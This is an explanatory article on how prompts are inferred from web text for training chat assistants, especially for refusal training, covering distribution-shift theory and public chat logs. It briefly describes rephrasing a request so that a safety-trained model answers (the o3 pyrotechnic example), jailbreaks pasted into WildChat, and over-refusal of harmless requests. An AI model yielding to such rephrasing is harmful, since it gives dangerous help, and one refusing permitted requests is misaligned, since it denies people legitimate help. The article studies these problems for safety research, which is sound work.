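# Do prompts inferred from responses resemble the requests real users send?

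## How prompts are inferred from responses and why safety training does it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models, which predict the next words in a text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. An example usually pairs a prompt (what the user typed) with a response (what the assistant should answer). In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way of using these pairs, the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make the response more probable given the prompt.

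Refusal training uses pairs in which the prompt asks for something harmful and the response declines. Developers can train on these pairs during fine-tuning or mix them into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from web text.

Good pairs of prompts and responses are expensive because people have to write them, while existing text is nearly free. So researchers also take existing text, treat it as the response, and have a model guess the prompt that would have produced it. This guess is called an inferred prompt. A real request is a message that a person sent to a deployed system for their own purposes.

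Here is an invented example, a paragraph from a household-tips website:

> Limescale collects in kettles wherever the tap water is hard. You can remove it by half-filling the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water, boiling it, and leaving it for an hour. The kettle then needs a good rinse and one boil of fresh water, which you pour away. Citric acid also works and smells less.

Given this paragraph, a model might infer the prompt "How do I remove limescale from a kettle with white vinegar, and is there an alternative that smells less?" A person with a chalky kettle might have typed "kettle limescail vinegar how much". Someone who had never heard of limescale might have asked "theres white bits floating in my tea is that safe", which is a question about health, not cleaning. Someone halfway through the job might have written "did the vinegar thing, still there. what now", which doesn't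 mention the kettle and asks for help that the paragraph only partly provides.

### Three ways to infer a prompt

One way to infer prompts is to train a backward model. An ordinary assistant model learns the probability of a response y given a prompt x, and a backward model, written r(x|y), learns the reverse. Researchers start with seed data, a small set of human-written pairs, and train the model to make each human prompt as probable as possible given its response, by minimising the sum of −log r(x|y) over the pairs. The model then generates prompts for texts that have none. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used 3,200 seed pairs to build the data for a model called Humpback. As *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes the method, a forward model trained on the same seed pairs then scores each new pair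 out of five, and only pairs that score five go into the final training set. The phrasing of the inferred prompts therefore depends heavily on a few thousand seed prompts and the people who wrote them.

A second way needs no seed data: ask a general-purpose language model to write the prompt. *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 a text labelled as an output and asked, "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?" For a rambling text about dipping pizza rolls in ranch dressing and mixing them into mac and cheese, the inferred prompt was "Describe your favorite snack food." The prompt fits the topic, but it is hard to imagine someone sending it to a chatbot. *LongForm* asked for formal instructions half the time, informal chatbot messages 30% of the time and search queries the remaining 20%. Köksal and colleagues chose these shares for variety and did not base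 them on how often people write in each style. *Suri* (2024) used much more formal prompts. For each long text, GPT-4-turbo wrote a main goal and a list of about ten constraints.

The remaining method is to take real queries, replace the specifics with blanks, and fill the blanks from a document. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) did this with about 18 million templates. Because the wording starts with real people, the resulting prompts seem like they should be realistic.

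Templated prompts may not resemble the requests real users send. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tried to extract templates from chat logs (released collections of conversations between people and chat models) in order to test models for political leanings. Most real prompts could not be split into a reusable frame and a replaceable filler. Three human annotators then ranked prompts by how likely a person was to have typed them. Real prompts took 39.2% of the first places, prompts that a model had written freely took 36.1%, and templated ones took 24.7%. Chalkidis filled the blanks by hand with topics and opinions, not with material from documents, so the result applies only loosely to document-filled templates. A more basic problem for refusal training is that Patel and colleagues removed harmful queries before making any templates.

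### Why inferred prompts come out complete

With all of these methods, the model has the text as input when it writes or completes the prompt, so the prompt asks for what the text contains. This is often an explicit requirement. Li and colleagues wanted a prompt that the document would answer correctly, and Patel and colleagues matched a template to a document only if the document could both fill the template's blanks and supply an answer.

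Researchers who build question-answering datasets found the same effect with human writers. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) points out that people who already know the answer put hints into their questions that someone looking for the answer would not. The problem is worst in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose question writers could see the relevant passage and reused its words.

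Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, set out to avoid this. They showed each writer only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article, asked for a question the writer wanted answered, and then paired the question with the top article from a Google search. The resulting questions were vaguer. For example, "What is sugar made from?" could be answered with a chemical formula or the name of a plant. Between 46% and 82% of the questions had no answer in the article. That figure should be close to zero for inferred prompts, because a prompt that its text doesn't answer counts as an error.

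Models also learn to borrow words from the response. *REInstruct* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a travel article offering advice for "your final trips of the summer". The inferred prompt is "Give me some safety tips for my final trips of the summer." A traveller is unlikely to use that phrase, which came from the article. Training on borrowed wording can hurt a model's performance. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) found that adding machine-generated questions to the training data frequently made a question-answering model worse on questions that shared few words with the text, while improving it on questions that shared many.

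People, meanwhile, leave out details, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that these omissions are not random, because people often skip what seems obvious to them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which annotators received a fully specified task to convey through a chat window, and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Those annotators had the specification in front of them, so people with only a rough idea of what they want presumably leave out more.

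Curation then makes inferred prompts even less like real ones. In *From Real to Synthetic*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 690,000 cleaned conversations and kept as examples for imitation only the 29,000 whose opening prompts met all seven of their criteria for a challenging request. They then generated new prompts from web documents and discarded those that met fewer than three of the criteria, reasoning that such prompts tend to be unclear or ambiguous. This is a reasonable way to build a training set, but it removes many of the prompts that would have looked like real requests. One of their inferred prompts, supposedly from a medical researcher, is a single sentence of about fifty words on thyroid samples. It spells out an abbreviation and explains what is wrong with the existing test.

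### Four senses of "resemble"

Inferred prompts could resemble real requests in topic, in wording and length, in purpose, or in how often each kind of request occurs. Evidence that they match in one of these respects is only weak evidence that they match in the others.

Topic is the easiest feature of a prompt to get right. The inferred prompt and the misspelled one are both about kettles, and a developer who wants prompts on that topic can start from texts about it.

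Average length can be a misleading measure of how closely model-written prompts resemble real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 queries from the logs of a Danish document-search system with three sets of model-written queries. The real queries averaged 7.0 words and a set of model-written keyword queries averaged 6.5, but 8.8% of the real queries were a single word, against 0.2% of the model-written ones. Only 21.0% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. People probably write more to a chatbot than to a search box, so these figures are more useful as a caution against relying on averages than as an estimate for chat.

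The purpose of a request is harder to infer from the response. Zhu and colleagues break a request down into a document, a user and a motivation, and have a model invent the user and the motivation from the document. The kettle paragraph would suggest somebody who wants a clean kettle, but it gives no sign of the tea drinker worried about being poisoned.

Real requests also tend to show their purpose less clearly. Chalkidis asked human annotators to identify the topic and the intent of each prompt, the intent being help with writing, information, or an exchange of opinions. On intent they scored 0.49 for real prompts and 0.82 for model-written ones. On topic, real prompts did slightly better, 0.99 against 0.92. Yet in the realism ranking the same two groups came out almost level, with mean ranks of 1.25 and 1.26. Prompts can pass for human one at a time and still state their purpose far more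 plainly than people do. (The model in this study worked from topic descriptions and sample prompts, not backwards from responses, so its output is a cousin of the inferred prompt.)

Frequency is a property of the whole collection, so reading prompts one at a time cannot reveal a mismatch. Real traffic, the full distribution of requests that a deployed system receives, is uneven. The logs that Chalkidis searched contained 324 relevant prompts about the adoption of AI, 150 about immigration and 4 about the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, though most of that conflict happened after the logs ended. The model-written set had 450 on each topic, by design. Inferred prompts have a different distribution again, which depends on the texts that people chose to publish and a developer chose to sample.

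### When a refusal replaces the text

Ordinary instruction data keeps the original text as the training target. Li and colleagues computed the training loss on the response only, so their model was not trained to write the inferred prompts. A stilted prompt still does some harm, because the model learns to connect the answer with an unnatural question, but the answer is one a person wrote. Chen and colleagues instead have a model rewrite the text as an assistant's answer. The travel article becomes a numbered list of tips but keeps most of its content.

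To make refusal data from a harmful text, a developer infers a request that the text would answer and pairs that request with a generated refusal. The developer discards the text itself, because the assistant should not produce it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built their RefuseWeb dataset this way from harmful web pages.

Both the prompt and the response are now synthetic, and the inferred prompt matters more. Polite refusals are much alike, so the responses teach the model little beyond how to decline. The model has to learn from the prompts which requests to decline, and this is the main thing refusal data is supposed to teach. A mismatch between inferred prompts and real requests might do little harm in ordinary instruction data, but here it affects that main lesson. This argument rests on the structure of the data, and experiments could still show that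 refusals carry over to real requests despite the mismatch.

Developers have a practical reason to accept the risk. Refusal training needs a wide range of harmful requests, and few organisations run a service popular enough to receive them, but harmful text is plentiful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applied the safety classifier from Maini and colleagues to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining data and found 27.6 billion, or 5.5%, in harmful documents. Maini and colleagues point out that deleting all such text would also delete useful information. Inferring requests from it is one way to use it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* avoids guessing requests by keeping each harmful document and attaching a moral reflection that averages 53 tokens.

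The wording of a request can determine whether a model with refusal training answers it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When they phrased the question as a terse engineering problem, o3 answered in full. When they asked for the same information but began by plainly asking how to light the charge, it refused. They attribute this to refusal training, which they say ties the decision to the intent that the prompt implies. This is a single example chosen to make the point, but it shows how unrealistic training prompts could cause problems.

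Training on inferred prompts could lead to two kinds of error. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the model should have declined; many papers report it as attack success rate. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. If the inferred prompts state bad intent openly and repeat the vocabulary of the harmful texts they were inferred from, a model trained on them might answer someone who makes the same harmful request indirectly, and refuse a nurse or a novelist who happens to use the same words.

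Developers have to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity-related tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A new model can improve in both respects, as OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra did over GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that included challenging requests from OpenAI's production traffic.

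OpenAI has also changed the reward in its safety training, which since GPT-5 has used what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The reward is now a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. Both range from 0 to 1, so an answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. Training therefore depends less on sorting requests into good and bad, but the model still learns from a particular set of prompts, and outright refusal is still one of the three kinds of response it learns to give.

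## What the theory of distribution shift predicts

Inferred prompts and real requests are two probability distributions over the messages a person could type. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it meets in use. The theory helps to locate the causes of a mismatch and measure its size, but it is much less useful for predicting how many wrong decisions the mismatch will cause.

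### Where the mismatch comes from

Let p(x,y) be how often real users send a prompt x that the text y would answer. (For a harmful request, y is the answer the assistant should not give.) This distribution factors into p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) is how often people want the text y, and p(x|y) is how often they use the prompt x to ask for it. To imitate this process, a developer who infers prompts from responses draws texts from a collection with distribution q(y), then generates a prompt for each text with a backward model r(x|y). The training pairs therefore follow q(y)r(x|y).

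The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over the real data, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For the pairs, it is

KL(p(x,y) || q(y)r(x|y)) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(y)p(x|y) / q(y)r(x|y) ]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the fraction comes apart into

KL(p(y) || q(y)) + Σ p(y) KL(p(x|y) || r(x|y))

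The term before the plus sign, the text gap, measures how far the developer's texts differ from the ones people want. The term after it, the guessing gap, measures how far the backward model's prompts for a text differ from the ones people would use. Neither term can be negative, so an error in one cannot cancel an error in the other.

As an invented example, suppose 20% of real requests call for a text about kettles and 80% for one about tax, while the developer's collection is split evenly between the two. The text gap is then 0.19, using natural logarithms. Suppose also that 70% of real requests are terse, but only 10% of the backward model's prompts are. The guessing gap is then 1.03. Even a perfect mix of documents would remove only the text gap, which is less than a sixth of the total.

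In refusal training the developer throws the text away, so only the gap between the prompts matters. The sum above is an upper limit on this gap, because the same total can also be split starting with the prompt. It then equals the gap between the two prompt distributions plus an average gap between the texts behind each prompt, and that average is never negative. So if the text gap and the guessing gap are both small, the prompts must be close to real ones. They can also be close when those gaps are large. For example, a collection with too many formal texts and a backward model that writes too casually could produce about the right mix of prompts by accident.

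Researchers in machine translation worked out much of this earlier, because they also generate inputs from outputs. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (Graça, Kim and colleagues, 2019) replaces the true probability of a source sentence given its translation with a generator, and concludes that the generator should match the true distribution. *Explaining and Generalizing Back-Translation through Wake-Sleep* (Cotterell and Kreutzer, 2018) reaches a similar condition by treating the missing source sentence as a hidden variable. Graça and colleagues could treat their target-language sentences as a fair sample of p(y), which leaves only the guessing gap. That assumption is harder to defend for web pages, since nobody chose them as answers to chatbot requests.

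### Why the likeliest prompt is a poor choice

Even a perfect backward model can produce unrealistic data if the developer always takes the most likely prompt. Suppose that for every household-tips text, people would send a full question 40% of the time, a few keywords 35% of the time and a half-finished complaint 25% of the time, and that the backward model has learned these figures exactly. Sampling from the model would give a training set with the same mix, but taking the most likely prompt for each text would give one with only full questions.

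The guessing gap is infinite when the data give zero probability to prompts that people do send. Beam search, a standard way of finding a likely sentence, has this effect. Graça and colleagues describe it as a generator that gives one sentence a probability of 1 and every other sentence 0. Less extreme settings that favour likely words also tend to widen the gap.

Curation can undo the benefit of sampling: if the chance of keeping a pair is s(x,y), the training data become proportional to q(y)r(x|y)s(x,y).

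### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has used inferred prompts to train a model to refuse harmful requests on one topic. Real traffic means only real users' requests on that topic. In the top two rows, a wrong decision is complying with a harmful request; in the bottom row, it is refusing a harmless one.

| Kind of request | Share of training prompts | Share of real traffic | Wrong decisions |
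| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit and harmful | 85% | 10% | 2% |
| Terse and harmful | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Harmless but similar | 5% | 30% | 15% |

On new prompts made the same way as the training prompts, the model's error rate is 0.85 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% + 0.05 × 15% = 4.45%. On real traffic it is 0.10 × 2% + 0.60 × 20% + 0.30 × 15% = 16.7%. The error rate for each kind of request is the same in both calculations, and only the mix of requests differs. A developer who tested only on inferred prompts would report just over a quarter of the error rate on real traffic.

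Total variation measures the size of the mismatch. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, here (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.75, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. Here that set is the explicit requests, which make up 85% of one distribution and 10% of the other.

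A total variation of 0.75 also determines how accurately anyone could tell inferred prompts from real ones by the kind of request alone. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation) / 2, or 87.5%. The best strategy is to label every explicit prompt as inferred and every other prompt as real, which is correct for 85% of the inferred prompts and 90% of the real ones.

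### Measuring the gap between real collections of text

Researchers estimate the gap from samples because nobody can list every possible prompt with its probability. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and checks its accuracy on examples it has not seen. If the samples come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay close to 50%. The classifier's most confident answers also help show where the samples differ, which a single distance does not.

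Accuracy near 50% could just mean that the classifier is weak. A statistically significant result can also reflect a trivial difference. With 10,000 test prompts, the standard deviation of the accuracy under guessing is half a percentage point. An accuracy of 52% would therefore be four standard deviations above chance, which is strong evidence that the inferred and real prompts differ, even though this classifier would be barely better than guessing at telling them apart.

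*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) distinguishes two errors: a model can produce text that people rarely write, and it can fail to produce text that people do write. KL divergence captures one or the other, depending on which distribution comes first, and it becomes infinite if something in the first distribution never occurs in the second. Comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two, which always covers both, avoids these problems. The Jensen-Shannon divergence uses an equal mixture and averages the two KL divergences to it. In the worked example it is 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, using base-2 logarithms.

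Pillutla and colleagues' measure, MAUVE, uses every mixture of human and machine text, from nearly all human to nearly all machine. Each mixture gives one value for each kind of error, and these values trace a curve. The score is the area under that curve, and a score of 1 means the distributions are identical. To compute it, they turn each text into a vector with a language model, group the vectors into clusters, and compare how often texts from each source fall into each cluster.

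MAUVE treats two prompts in the same cluster as the same, however differently a safety-trained model might treat them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, found a similar problem with user simulators (models that play the part of the user). The simulators looked close to real users when they compared raw conversations, but far from them when they compared descriptions of how the users behaved. They also measured the gap between two groups of real users, which is sensible because even that gap is not quite zero.

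Prompt collections can differ greatly from real requests. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) compared several collections with real requests from the chat log LMSYS-Chat-1M. FLAN, a training set built from older language-processing tasks, had a MAUVE similarity score of 0.124. Prompts from models fine-tuned on the real requests scored between 0.893 and 0.999. Those models learned to write prompts directly rather than inferring them from responses, so their scores are weak evidence about inferred prompts.

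### Correcting the mix with weights

In the worked example, the mix of requests changes but the right decision for each request does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The standard remedy is to weight each training example by the density ratio, which is the probability of its input in the target population divided by its probability in the training data. Shimodaira (2000) used this weighting in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. An explicit prompt would get a weight of 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12, while a terse prompt or a harmless one would get a weight of 6.

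With these weights, the error on held-out inferred prompts is 16.7%, the same as on real traffic. So a developer who knew the ratios could estimate performance on real requests without labels for any of them. The estimate would be noisy, though, because a few terse and harmless prompts have most of the total weight. The effective number of examples, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is only about 185 for 1,000 weighted prompts.

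One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. In the worked example, taking the square roots of the weights would make the 1,000 prompts count for about 434, but explicit requests would still make up 44% of the weighted data, compared with 10% of real traffic.

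Whether weights also help in training is less clear. Shimodaira proved that, with enough data, the density ratio is the best weight if the model cannot represent the true relationship, and equal weights are best if it can. With moderate amounts of data, the best choice is somewhere between the two. A large language model may be flexible enough for equal weights to suffice, but it could still fail to learn the right decision from a handful of terse examples.

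Experiments with neural networks give another reason for doubt. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights had a significant effect early in training, but that the effect then faded. After enough training, for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Penalising large parameters, a form of regularisation, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in a smaller set of experiments. The effect probably fades because a network that can fit every training example does not have to fit some worse in order to fit others better. Fine-tuning often stops well before the network fits every example, so weights may matter more for refusal training than these results suggest.

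Weighting can't help with requests that are missing from the training data. Suppose 10% of real traffic consisted of harmful requests spread over several innocent-looking messages, and the inferred prompts included none of these. The density ratio for these requests would be 0.10 divided by zero, and there would be no examples to weight. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assumption. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), a large part of existing work requires the ratio either to stay below some limit or to be known exactly. A developer working with inferred prompts can't count on either condition being met.

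Yu and colleagues had to deal with this in practice. They sorted a million synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters, counted how many real requests fell nearest to each cluster, and sampled the synthetic prompts to match. If a cluster has too few synthetic prompts, their algorithm stops, and more have to be generated. Selecting 180,000 prompts required a starting pool of at least 574,000. A model trained on the matched prompts beat a FLAN-trained baseline in 67.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 62.7% without matching and 68.9% for a model trained on the real requests. This is decent evidence that closing a measured gap can improve a model's answers. However, they did not test refusals, and their generators had already learned from real requests, so the pool contained most of what they needed.

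### How much error the theory allows

A developer who can't get real requests with labels might still want a guarantee. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved upper limits on a classifier's error in a new setting. Their results cover decisions with two outcomes, which fits a choice between refusing and answering. The simpler limit is

target error ≤ source error + d₁ + difference in labels

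Source error is the error on the kind of data used for training, which is 4.45% in the worked example. d₁ is twice the total variation, so it is 1.5. The difference in labels is how often the right decision for the same prompt differs between the two settings, averaged over whichever distribution makes it smaller. Here it is zero. The limit is therefore 154.45%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

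Ben-David and colleagues knew that this version was too loose, and that nobody can estimate d₁ reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. Their main result replaces it with a quantity that depends on the classifiers under consideration:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + sampling term + λ

Two decision rules that the model could learn may disagree on some prompts, and those prompts may be more common in one setting than in the other. The quantity d is twice the largest such difference in frequency across all pairs of rules. It excludes differences between prompts that could not affect any available rule's decisions, which is its main improvement over d₁. The sampling term covers the uncertainty from estimating d with a limited number of prompts. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule could achieve. If λ is large, no rule works well in both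 settings, and training on the source data is not a promising approach.

If the model can learn to treat explicit requests differently from the rest, ½d is 0.75 in the worked example. The limit is then 79.45% before adding the sampling term and λ, while the true error is 16.7%. The sampling term grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of decision rules is. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a million prompts from each setting and 95% confidence, the term is 0.68. A large language model's VC dimension is presumably much higher than 1,000.

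These limits are loose because they have to hold in the worst case, where the model gets every request wrong in the categories that are more common in real traffic. If the developer knows that error rates range only from 2% to 20%, the increase can be at most 0.75 × 18, or 13.5 percentage points, giving a limit of 17.95%, which is close to the true error rate. But finding that range means measuring the error rate for each kind of request, which is most of the work the limit was supposed to save.

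### A gap without harm, and harm without a gap

Whether a large measured gap causes problems depends on whether the requests that the training data under-represent are also the ones the model gets wrong, and comparing prompts alone cannot establish that. If the shares in the worked example stayed the same but the error rates were 20% for explicit requests and 2% for the other two kinds, total variation would still be 0.75, but the error would fall from 17.3% on inferred prompts to 3.8% on real traffic. Similarly, if a backward model ended every prompt with a question mark and people never used one, a classifier could tell inferred prompts from real ones every time, even though refusals might not depend on punctuation at all.

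The opposite case is more worrying for refusal training. Under covariate shift, the same prompt calls for the same decision in both settings, an assumption Ben-David and colleagues deliberately avoid. For example, given a page on which an extremist group addresses its new recruits, a backward model might infer the prompt "What does this group tell people who join?" The developer, seeing a harmful page, would pair that prompt with a refusal. But a content moderator deciding whether to remove a post might type the same words, and so might a student writing an essay on radicalisation.

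Suppose, again with invented numbers, that prompts like this make up a tenth of both the training data and real traffic, that 70% of the people who send them should get an answer, and that everything else matches. The two prompt distributions are then identical, so total variation is 0, MAUVE is 1, and no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. Yet a model that learned its training labels perfectly would make no errors on inferred prompts and wrongly refuse 7% of real traffic.

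Weighting does nothing here, because every weight is 1. If such prompts were more common in real traffic than in the training data, weighting would make the model learn the wrong labels more thoroughly. More accurate inferred prompts wouldn't help either, since the backward model has already produced exactly what people type. The labels are wrong because they come from the page, while the right label depends on who is asking. Even with correct labels, a model that saw only these words could do no better than answer everyone, which would leave harmful compliance on 3% of traffic. To do better, it would need more context, such as the earlier messages in the conversation, which a prompt inferred from a web page usually lacks.

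## Released chat logs as a record of real requests

Released chat logs let researchers outside the AI companies read what people type, including the earlier messages in a conversation. To check whether model-written prompts are realistic, researchers often compare them with WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both contain real requests, but from an unusual group of users, and the original releases end in May 2024 (WildChat) and August 2023 (LMSYS-Chat-1M).

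### How the logs came about

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues put two free chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI models. Users didn't need an account, but in return for free access they had to agree to the collection of their conversations and then agree again, in a pop-up window, to publication. The researchers collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024.

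*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of one million conversations from a website where visitors could chat with one model or put the same question to two models side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. The conversations involve 25 models, but about half were with Vicuna, an open model that was the site's default.

Most of the figures below come from Zhao and colleagues, who measured both logs with the same tools. Their toxicity figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is based on a sample of only 1,000.

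| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Average user message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Turns per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| User messages flagged as toxic by OpenAI's classifier | 6.1% | 3.1% |

The way each log was collected affected whose requests it contains. Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users had some connection to the IT community, and that others came from the Reddit forums where people shared the link. Anonymity may have attracted people with requests they would not make from a registered account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat also drew people on lower incomes and people in countries where ChatGPT is banned. About a quarter of WildChat's users were in Russia or China, which fits this suggestion.

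Many LMSYS visitors came to test models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the conversations evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them. These prompts are still real requests, because the visitors wanted to find out what a model would do. But people who rely on an assistant for everyday work probably send far fewer such prompts.

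### What people typed

The standard deviation of message length in WildChat is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the average. A few very long messages must therefore account for much of that average, and people probably pasted documents or code into them. In Alpaca, a training set of model-written prompts, the average is 20 tokens and the standard deviation is 15. Length also depends on the product. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that WildChat prompts are, on average, about ten times as long as prompts to models with web search.

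Many messages are ambiguous. One WildChat prompt reads "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which could be a question about the price or about getting the engine to start. Another user asked in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", using the English word. A third asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then asked for PHP code to split a bill. A backward model working from a web page is unlikely to infer that conversation, because few pages cover both subjects. Zhao and colleagues picked these examples by hand and don't report how often ambiguity, mixed languages or changes of subject occur.

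Some of the variety in wording comes from differences between people. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users and separated each task from the words around it. Regular users kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three sessions. But within about five sessions they settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests, which differed between users. If one backward model writes every inferred prompt, the prompts could cover the tasks well but still lack this range of personal habits.

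Both logs are also very repetitive. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single template in 81,196 WildChat conversations and kept 384,336 conversations after removing near-duplicates. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used a different method and kept about 520,000. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the message "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" appears almost 1,000 times. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) removed this message and other prompts that looked automated, which reduced 777,000 English conversations to 295,000.

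Whether to remove duplicate requests from a chat log depends on what the log is used for. A template that a script sent 80,000 times is little evidence of how people write, so it should not dominate a comparison of wording. There is more reason to keep the duplicates when studying how often a system receives each kind of request.

Harmful requests make it harder to decide whether to remove duplicates. Some WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that they had found online. The most common one, "Narotica", appears 3,903 times from 211 users. Removing duplicates would nearly eliminate it, although a deployed model would have had to handle it thousands of times. A backward model would also have difficulty inferring it, because the resulting story would contain little evidence of the page of instructions that came before it.

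The logs contain less evidence about harmful requests than their size suggests. At least one of two classifiers, OpenAI's moderation classifier and Detoxify, flagged 10.5% of WildChat's user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. Of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so a researcher would find far fewer real requests about weapons or fraud. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI's classifier flagged about 54,000 of its conversations, but only 863 of those involved self-harm.

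A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes conversations with newer models such as GPT-4o. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public version excludes conversations flagged as toxic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that this removed 1.54 million conversations, about a third of the total. The public version is therefore a poor source for testing refusals of harmful requests, though it could still help measure over-refusal.

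### How private traffic differs

Companies that run popular chatbots have much better samples, but they generally publish only summaries. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations, and programming made up a relatively small share. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%.

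In a sample of 1,000 conversations from the public WildChat logs, 62% fell under assisted or creative writing, while Zheng and colleagues found that most questions in the public LMSYS logs concerned coding and software. The studies used different categories, so their results are not directly comparable, but the choice of labels seems unlikely to explain the gap in coding.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, provide a cleaner comparison because they applied the same classifier to WildChat and to private conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6% in WildChat. WildChat's mix of purposes and topics was closest to that of Copilot's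 most active users, but matched it only loosely. Some of these differences must reflect the products, since people presumably go to a search engine's chatbot to look things up. The later part of WildChat-4.8M also contained so many automated templates that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything after August 2024.

WildChat also underrepresents long conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people for copies of their ChatGPT histories. Conversations in these histories averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 for a sample of WildChat's heaviest users. The most common topics in the histories were health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%). Karnam and colleagues point out that WildChat users knew others would read their messages, which could have changed what they wrote. The paid participants had written many of their messages before they heard of the study.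 However, they were not a random sample, because each needed at least 100 conversations and had to be willing to share them.

The public logs contain little workplace use, and the consumer studies also leave much of it out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which samples ChatGPT messages up to September 2026, covers only the plans that individuals manage. Separate studies cover organisations. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace assistant, and *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used more than 17 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages for one part of its analysis.

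Real traffic therefore differs between products and changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for more kinds of tasks the longer they have it, and that its users are becoming more diverse. A developer could use such studies to check the topics of a set of inferred prompts, but they are much less useful for checking the wording, because outsiders can't read the messages.

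### Can WildChat predict how a new model will behave?

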